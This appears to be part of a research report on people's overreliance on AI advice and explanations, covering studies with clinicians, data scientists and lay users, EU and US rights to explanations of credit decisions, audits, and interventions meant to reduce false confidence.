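*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a related objection to the four-way table of reliance. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical details. An AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the table, a lender who follows the AI's advice relies on it appropriately in one case and overrelies in the other, although she could not tell the two apart. Fok and Weld would rather call reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right.

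Their definition is fairer to the lender because it doesn't blame her for bad luck. The table still works for comparing explanations over many cases, because luck should affect people with and without explanations about equally. But a patient who gets one of the AI's rare wrong diagnoses needs someone to notice the error, and a policy of trusting whichever party is usually right won't help him.

### Clinicians and biased models

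Professionals might do better than the public because they can compare an explanation with what they already know. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The participants read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI help, they got 73.0 per cent of the diagnoses right.

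An ordinary AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw heat maps of the X-rays. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps could have slightly increased the loss in accuracy or reversed more than half of it.

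Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps explaining its predictions should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had meant the explanations to be obviously wrong and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the predictions.

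The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, by contrast, noticed that the wolf-and-husky model relied on snow. But they were asked to judge the model, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients and saw only three biased predictions each. To use the heat map, a clinician had to know that a bright patch over a bone meant the model had used the bone, work out why that was a problem, and then ignore the prediction. The clinician study was also an online survey with fairly young participants, so clinicians who use one system every day might learn to recognise its faults, or might stop looking at the heat maps.

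Later research on medical images has found similarly small benefits. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. Only the improvement from the prediction was statistically significant. The review rated eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence is weak both for and against the claim that explanations help clinicians.

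*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the AI's advice in that study was always correct. Clinicians therefore could not overrely on it, and anything that made them more likely to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

### Data scientists and their own tools

Makers of explanation tools often design them for data scientists, who know how models work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use such tools to examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for a simpler kind of model that fits a separate curve for each factor's effect and adds the effects together.

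The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed this. Three realised that the data contained education twice, in different forms, which can make each version look less important than education really is. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for one category.

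They did much better on other tasks. Ten of the 11 saw that a model trained on incomes from 1994 might fail on current data, but the researchers had asked them directly whether it would still work. The study had no comparison group working without the tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered. But it shows that people who build models for a living can study correct charts and miss faults that affect those charts.

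Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and some trusted a tool because it was publicly available. Participants tended to favour deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it. They did so even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense, though more experienced participants did so less often.

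Experience therefore seems to offer some protection, but technical training alone may not. In a study reported by VentureBeat, 96 students on computing and AI courses and 53 online workers watched robots fetch supplies across a field of rolling boulders. One robot gave reasons for its moves, another only announced them and a third displayed only numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, the students because they overestimated what they could learn from the numbers and the online workers because numbers looked intelligent. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and lay users misused explanation tools or trusted them too much.

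Knowing the answer helps people notice the AI's mistakes more than an explanation does. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80 per cent of the time when they said they immediately knew the solution. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged it correctly 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

### Does an explanation make the answer easier to check?

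Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They checked whether people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation did better than both people working alone and the AI alone. In 21 results, people with explanations did not. In three more they did, but so did people who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations. The explanation clearly helped only in the other five.

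This is a count of results rather than a pooled estimate of the effect, so it gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one and doesn't show how much an explanation changed anyone's accuracy. The standard is also demanding, because an explanation that raised people's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would count as a failure if the AI alone scored 85. Still, if explanations were generally good at exposing an AI's mistakes, people who had them should beat the AI more often than this.

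According to Fok and Weld, explanations helped in those five cases because they made the answer easier to check. One task was to decide whether a maze had a way through. If the AI only answers yes, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, she can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answer unless the route fails, in which case she solves the maze herself.

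Even a poor AI can be useful in this way. Suppose it is right 10 per cent of the time and a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, and solves the remaining problems herself, her accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

or 82 per cent, which is better than either of them alone.

Most explanations are harder to check than a route through a maze. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly judges a film review to be positive and highlights the sentences of praise that influenced it. The explanation may accurately show why the AI gave its answer, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to discover this, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. A highlighted sentence is much more useful when the question is where Einstein was born and the sentence comes from a reliable encyclopaedia,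 because the reader can confirm the answer at a glance.

Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. For example, a route through a maze is equally easy to check however the AI found it. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the system will behave in other cases.

Kim and colleagues' results mostly fit this argument. People accepted more wrong answers when Theta gave explanations, which restated the case for an answer in more detail, and fewer when it gave sources, which offered a way to check the answer. The explanation about Brazil contained the figures needed to refute its own answer. But about 70 per cent of people accepted answers that the accompanying explanations contradicted, and most participants never opened a source, so making an answer easy to check doesn't ensure that people will check it.

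Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by exposing a fatal flaw, such as a cancer detector's reliance on a mark outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps showed much the same flaw, a pneumonia detector's reliance on bone, yet they did little to restore clinicians' accuracy. This may be partly because a heat map can discredit a prediction without showing what is wrong with the patient, so a clinician who spots the flaw still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

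The results on the exam problems are also hard to explain. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem should have been the least able to check a derivation, but they judged 57 to 59 per cent of answers correctly with a trace, a summary or a two-sided explanation, compared with 47 per cent with no explanation. Perhaps they could follow steps they couldn't have thought of themselves, or noticed hesitation in the text. Chance is also a serious possibility because the subgroups are small.

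Fok and Weld's argument would be easier to test if, before running an experiment, researchers measured how long each explanation takes to check. Otherwise, whenever an explanation fails to help, they can say afterwards that it was too hard to check. Fok and Weld classified the 29 results after the outcomes were known.

Some decisions can't be checked when they are made, however good the explanation is. A loan officer can confirm an applicant's income and the missed payments that the model counted against her, but whether she will repay the loan depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as illness or job loss.

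## Does a right to an explanation protect the people an AI system judges?

A loan officer who doubts an AI system's score can ask for more documents before deciding. The applicant gets only the decision, and how much more she can learn depends on where she lives. In the European Union she can demand an explanation of an automated decision, and in the United States the lender must give her its reasons for refusing a loan.

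Suppose a lender refuses a self-employed translator because a model gave her a poor score. Unknown to her, three things went wrong. Her credit file lists a missed payment by somebody with a similar name. The model marks down translators, perhaps because its training data contained only a few, who happened to default. Among applicants who would have repaid, it also turns away more women than men. She could get the missed payment corrected if she saw it, and she could dispute the treatment of translators if she knew about it, but nothing in her own file would show her that the model treats men and women differently.

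### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A lender may still automate its decisions if it needs to do so for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents. The applicant can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. She is also entitled to a copy of her personal data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase requires.

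The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation, although CK had received nothing new since.

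CK had only a score showing very good credit standing and a statement that the company gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her next appeal saw clear signs that this information was false, because the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. CK could tell that something was wrong because she had been refused despite a very good score. If the company had sent her a mediocre score and an equally vague explanation, she would not have had that clue.

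The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the explanation against other results.

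The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, and having a complicated system does not excuse a company from the duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's two results did differ, the company also had to explain how it had reached the one behind the refusal.

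The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal duty, but "concise" means that the company has to simplify. The judgment gives little guidance on how much it may leave out, and any short account of a model with a hundred decision trees leaves out a great deal. A counterfactual can be both short and exactly true, but the company can still choose its favorite from many true ones, as Hinns and colleagues showed with the woman whose gender had counted against her.

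The ruling improved the applicant's position on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. An official can now compare the explanation with the real calculation, although CK may never be able to do so herself.

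According to its press release on the case, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court. CK's case therefore went back to Vienna more than five years after she had won a final judgment, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### What the translator would learn in Europe

If the translator lives in Vienna, she will probably make her most useful discovery in the copy of her data. It should include the missed payment, which she can recognise as someone else's and have corrected. She doesn't need to understand the model to do this, and the Court of Justice treats the right to a copy of the data as separate from the right to an explanation.

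The explanation should also reveal that the lender used her profession, and perhaps that the model would have accepted a teacher with the same finances. She could then tell the lender that her income has been steady for ten years and ask a person to reconsider. But the GDPR does not require that person to agree with her, or the lender to stop marking down translators. If gender is not one of the model's inputs, an accurate explanation of her score won't mention it, even if other inputs put women at a disadvantage.

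These rights depend on the decision being fully automated. A lender can't avoid them just by buying the score from another company. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. But if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and reaches her own conclusion, the applicant may lose the right to an explanation of the logic, even though the score could still have decided the outcome.

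### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's newer AI Act covers many of these mixed decisions. *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system and the decision seriously affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if a human makes the final decision. The organisation must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

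According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud are not. If fraud software had flagged the translator's application, she could not use Article 86. She also could not use it where other EU law already gives her the same right, so she would rely on the GDPR for a fully automated refusal. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, argues that these exceptions may limit Article 86's practical effect.

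For now, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act probably has no effect. Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted that July, left that date in place but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It also postponed the main duties for those systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone uses.

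In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission had explained to member states that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect. The Commission was describing its original proposal, which set the dates differently. The final text postpones the same definition, so the reasoning still seems right, although only a court can settle the question.

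Some applicants may have to wait much longer. The Act will cover a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private lender that keeps its old model could therefore owe the translator no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Enforcement is also behind schedule. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) found that most member states were not on track to meet the August 2026 deadline for naming the authorities responsible for it.

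### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its accompanying rules, Regulation B. A lender must normally notify a refused applicant within 30 days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The written notice must either give specific reasons or, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

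The reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant must include the principal ones and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't simply cite its internal policies or write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, it also can't just list the key factors behind her credit score. But the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "occupation" could be enough.

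In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued guidance on how this applies to complex algorithms. Lenders could not use the excuse that their technology was too opaque to understand, and they could not always rely on the standard checklist of reasons. JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials* quotes an example from the guidance that is very close to the translator's case. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, telling her that she had "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law.

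The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with 65 others (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. But lenders now have less reason to expect the federal regulator to object to a vague notice.

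A translator in Ohio who is refused credit might receive a notice listing "delinquent credit obligations" and "occupation" as the reasons. She could check the first against her credit file. Under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the lender must name the agency that supplied the file, and she can get a free copy and dispute the missed payment. From the second, she would learn that her profession counted against her, but not by how much or what would have changed the result. She could complain to a regulator or sue if she suspected illegal discrimination, but federal law gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

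Unlike the translator in Vienna, she doesn't have to find out first that a model was involved, because the lender must send her the notice whether a person or a computer made the decision. The weak point is the phrase "principal reasons", which makes sense only if a model's reasons have a clear order of importance. Different methods often rank a model's factors differently, and a ranking can leave out a factor that would have changed the result, so a lender could honestly follow an accepted method and still send her a misleading list.

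### Why an explanation can give false comfort

A lender that refuses an applicant would like her to accept the decision without complaining, suing or calling a newspaper. It may also want to keep its methods from competitors. It can write an explanation that serves these interests without lying. If her profession and her short credit history mattered about equally, the lender can emphasise the credit history, which sounds reasonable and is hard to dispute. Research has shown that an explanation can make an unfair model look fair.

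CK's case does not establish why Dun & Bradstreet's information seemed to contradict the refusal, and the company may have made an honest mistake. But for most of the dispute, only the company that had produced the assessment could say whether its explanation was true. An applicant who gets a polite, specific letter will usually assume that someone has checked it.

Even an honest explanation of one decision can't show a pattern across many people. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, all of whom would repay, and the model refuses 100 of the women and 50 of the men. The lender might tell each refused woman, accurately, that she hadn't been in her job long enough. Women may more often have changed jobs after having children, so this factor could produce much of the difference. But each woman sees only her own employment record, and the letter makes it seem that the problem lies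 with her. Someone would have to compare all 2,000 decisions to find the pattern.

This argument is convincing about what a single explanation can reveal, but less so as a reason to do without explanations. An applicant who receives no reasons can't see the pattern either, and she has less chance of finding the missed payment. Explanations do harm mainly when they replace other checks, for example if a regulator decides not to test a lender's model because the lender sends out good letters.

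### Explanations as a step towards a complaint

Defenders of the right to an explanation generally don't expect it to protect anyone by itself. In CK's case, the Court of Justice described the right's main purpose as enabling people to give their views on a decision and contest it. Someone who doesn't know the reasons can only object that the result is wrong.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) develops this idea for the AI Act. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, proposes that consumers first ask an organisation to explain its decision, then complain to the authorities if the explanation suggests that it broke the rules. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse. It warns that the right could become a formality without clear guidelines.

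The missed payment shows how well this can work. The translator knows that she never missed the payment, but the lender doesn't, so one accurate reason is enough to lead her to the error, without a description of the whole model. Her bank statements can prove the error.

BEUC hopes explanations will help people discover whether a system used biased data or was properly tested. People are unlikely to learn either from an account of the main elements of one decision. A lender could be required to attach its test results, but very few applicants could judge them. A consumer organisation might be able to, and it could also collect letters from hundreds of refused applicants and look for similarities. Without information about accepted applicants, it could find grounds for an investigation but rarely prove discrimination.

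Contesting a decision helps other people only if the result reaches them. The result of Deanna Amato's Robodebt case did reach others, but the earlier tribunal rulings were unpublished and did not. If the translator persuades her lender to reconsider, the lender can approve her loan and still mark down every other translator.

### Audits, disclosure and human review

An audit starts from the whole set of decisions. An auditor can compare how a lender's model treats men and women, or feed it pairs of applications that differ only in profession. Similar testing exposed the bias in Amazon's CV-screening tool. In the Dutch benefits affair, the data protection authority could establish that the use of nationality was discriminatory, which individual parents could not have worked out from their own letters.

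Loan decisions are hard to audit because a lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It therefore can't directly count how many good applicants its model rejected, which is the mistake that matters most to the translator. The error profiles that Cofone and Strandburg want lenders to publish would lack this count too. An auditor can compare refusal rates among applicants with similar finances, or find out how refused applicants did with other lenders. The lender could also accept a small random sample of people just below its cut-off and see how many repay, though this would cost it some money.

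EU law makes audits easier without always requiring them. The July 2026 amendment lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias when nothing else would work. But it does not require them to look, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment also confirms that public bodies responsible for fundamental rights, including equality, can obtain documents about AI systems through the authorities that enforce the Act. This could give them evidence that no individual applicant would receive.

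Disclosure duties cost less than audits, and they help people use their other rights. Large majorities of Americans want to be told when a model is used to judge them, and the GDPR already requires organisations to inform people about fully automated decisions. But announcing that a lender uses AI does not make its model fairer. Publishing refusal rates by group would put more pressure on the lender if somebody compares them.

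The table shows which of the translator's three problems each remedy could reveal or correct.

| Remedy | Somebody else's missed payment | Mark against translators | More good women refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of her data | Yes, if she reads it | No | No |
| Explanation of her refusal | Often | Yes, if it names her profession | No |
| Human review | Yes, if she can prove the error | Only if the reviewer may overrule the model | No |
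| Published figures for each group | No | Only if they cover professions | Partly |
| Independent audit | Rarely | Yes, if the auditor tests professions | Often |

People tend to prefer human review as a remedy, and the GDPR guarantees it for many automated decisions. But many people don't know they can ask for it. The Dutch benefits officials and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment are also discouraging examples of how reviewers perform. A reviewer who hears from the applicant has an advantage over both groups, because the applicant can provide new facts. That advantage disappears if the reviewer has five minutes for each case and must justify every departure from the score.

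The evidence for audits and disclosure comes mostly from individual successes. The Amazon and Dutch cases show that outside or internal scrutiny can find unfair treatment, but not how often scrutiny misses it or how many wrongful decisions a legal duty to audit would prevent. Measuring the effect of such a duty would require comparing similar lenders with and without it. An auditor whom the lender chooses and pays also has an interest in the result, much as the lender does when it writes its own explanations. Regulators can reduce this problem by choosing the auditor themselves or by requiring the lender to keep its data so that someone else can repeat the test.

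## What reduces false confidence?

Audits can find unfair patterns across thousands of decisions, but users still have to decide whether to believe each answer. Researchers have tried to help users by making them think before they see the answer, improving the explanation, replacing the model with one whose workings they can follow, or teaching them about AI.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

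Someone who sees an AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. If she has already formed her own answer, a disagreement warns her that one of the two is wrong. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for devices that make people stop and think. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such devices with 199 people online. Participants saw photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see it.

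When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 per cent if they used one of the three devices. With the devices, the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. But people without AI got 49 per cent right on the same meals, so the devices undid only part of the harm. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be chance.

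The devices did not improve results across all the meals. People picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with them and 56 per cent without. Catching more of the AI's mistakes should have raised that figure by nearly 5 points, so people must have done worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly roughly 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. They evidently rejected some good suggestions or never asked for them.

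Participants also found the systems with these devices more complex, and the people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. With the devices, people who enjoy mental effort made fully correct decisions on 11 per cent of the AI's bad suggestions, up from 2 per cent. For everyone else, the increase was at most about half as large and may have been due to chance.

Thinking first also takes time. In the experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays from a set of documents. Those with enough time kept up the quality of their essays best if they worked alone before they got a language model. When time was short, working alone first brought little benefit. Simply making people wait may not suit chatbots. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026)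 tried long delays but dropped them, and suggests they make more sense for discouraging people from using a distracting app.

### Rejecting bad advice and good advice together

An intervention can reduce overreliance without improving anyone's judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

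One group saw the advice with its supporting explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice. A third saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument for an answer but not the answer, and had to work out which option the argument supported. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

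| What the group saw | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Advice and disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting cut overreliance by 18 points, but it also reduced how often people followed good advice by 14 points. It mostly made people more suspicious of all the advice, and they were hardly better at telling good advice from bad.

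As with explanations, whether highlighting helps depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right in half of all disagreements, highlighting would raise the share of correct decisions about whether to follow its advice from 55 to 57 per cent. If it were right in 90 per cent of them, highlighting would lower that share from 64 to 53 per cent.

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less bad advice and slightly more good advice. This was the only statistically significant improvement among the 12 comparisons of this kind that Bo and colleagues made across the two tasks, so it could easily be luck. It is therefore weak evidence that a single sentence works better than cleverer designs. The disclaimer did not clearly improve judgement on the jars. People may also stop reading a warning that appears under every answer. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions "alert fatigue"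 among doctors and research in which forcing devices made people defer to machines even more.

Confidence was a poor guide in this experiment too. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one. Because every group answered alone first, the experiment measured what the other techniques added to that step, but not how much the step itself helped.

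### Writing down a reason

The clearest success comes from a university data science course. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students write a short research proposal and then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with invented references, or a conclusion that the planned analysis couldn't support.

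Of the 129 students in the main comparison, half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who wrote reasons accepted 41 per cent of flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent for those who didn't. They accepted 86 per cent of sound suggestions, compared with 81 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions was 45 points with written reasons and 16 without, so the students who wrote reasons were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

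The students' reasons were often thin. Those who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote things like "worth adding" or said that extra evidence is always nice. Those who rejected the faulty conclusion usually identified the mistake, but many who rejected an irrelevant data source or a badly chosen structure said only that they didn't need it. Having to write a reason may have made students reread the suggestion, even when they wrote down little of their thinking.

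The students also knew their subject and had just written the proposals themselves. An intervention that makes people think can only draw on knowledge they already have. Bo and colleagues' participants got only 36 per cent of the logic questions right on their own, so many could not have recognised a bad argument however long they looked at it.

Among students who did not accept everything, written reasons raised the median time for the eight decisions from about two minutes to about five. The extra time is reasonable for coursework, but few people would spend it on every email a chatbot drafts.

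Asking people questions about the AI's work has been less successful. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied the plans that some AI tools display before they write a document. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

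According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance. They did so compared with the what-if questions, but not significantly compared with no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group with questions about assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group without questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that received them overlooked the most errors.

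Paying people for correct answers also makes them more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When people were paid for accuracy, they followed the advice less and got more answers right. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI advice.

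### Ranges instead of single changes

A counterfactual explanation might state that a model would have valued a house at €50,000 less if the living area had been 90 square metres. A range explanation might state that this holds for any area between 85 and 95 square metres. The reader learns how far the area can vary before the statement may stop being true. Günther and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect this to help, since it favours explanations that hold for a whole region.

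Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested explanations with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. Each person saw either no explanation, a SHAP list of important factors, a single counterfactual or a range. In the first part, they saw the AI's estimate and any explanation before giving their own estimate. People shown ranges came closer to the true prices than people shown no explanation.

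The researchers call this an improvement in understanding, but it doesn't count as tested understanding in this report. A person can get closer to the true price by relying more on a decent estimate, without learning how the model produced it. In the second part of the study, participants had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses, and no type of explanation clearly helped.

In the last part, people chose whether to estimate a price themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, as long as all the facts about the house were visible. This was probably sensible on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they made the estimate themselves. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have noticed when it deserved less trust.

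The advantage of ranges over other explanations is also uncertain. People given single counterfactuals did slightly worse than people given ranges, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the ranges added almost no time, since all the groups took about 25 minutes.

### Telling people what an explanation leaves out

Better explanations won't help much if people infer more from them than they show. Xuan and colleagues began *Explanation Navigator* by interviewing nine people about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three explanations of one score: a factor chart, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed. The researchers asked four questions about each explanation, knowing that no single explanation could answer all four.

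People rarely said that the answer was missing. All nine assumed the steepest or most striking curve showed which factor mattered most to the applicant's score, but the curves don't show that. Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably help. Some people used one explanation to confirm what they had wrongly concluded from another, and some ignored the one that didn't fit.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer a user's question. If the explanation can't, the chatbot tells the user why and shows one that can. Suppose a user looks at the curves and asks which factor mattered most. The chatbot tells her that the curves show what would happen if one factor changed, not how much each contributed, and brings up a factor chart.

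In an online experiment, 316 people practised with two applicants and then answered ten questions about two others without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right response was that they couldn't tell from the explanation.

| Practice with | Recognised what a factor chart could not show | Recognised what the curves could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that only pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
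| The full chatbot | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the chatbot, people did better on the questions that could be answered from the explanation, with accuracy on the factor chart rising from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. If the chatbot had merely taught them to answer "cannot tell", they should have done worse on these questions.

The chatbot groups also had more practice, and some of their gain may come from the extra time. Their sessions averaged about 16 minutes, compared with 10 for people who saw only explanations. But the full chatbot did much better than the one that only pointed out limits, even though those two groups spent nearly the same time.

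People who used the chatbot got better at reading the explanations, but they did not find them significantly easier or harder to understand than others did. The researchers did not test whether people caught more of the model's mistakes, and someone who reads a chart correctly can still be misled if the chart misrepresents the model.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail and loans, instead of explaining opaque ones. She pointed out that if an after-the-fact explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who rely on it can't tell which.

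Like Cofone and Strandburg, Rudin argued that a readable model often does about as well as an opaque one, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as someone's age and number of previous offences. One of her examples was a list of three or four rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites several other studies in which simple models matched complex ones.

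Their own experiments tested whether seeing how a simple model works helps the people who use it. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a model that multiplied each factor by a fixed number and added the results. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two factors (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The versions gave the same predictions for almost all the flats, so only the presentation differed.

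People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which is what a readable model should achieve. But for ordinary flats, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-factor model, although they would have done better if they had.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

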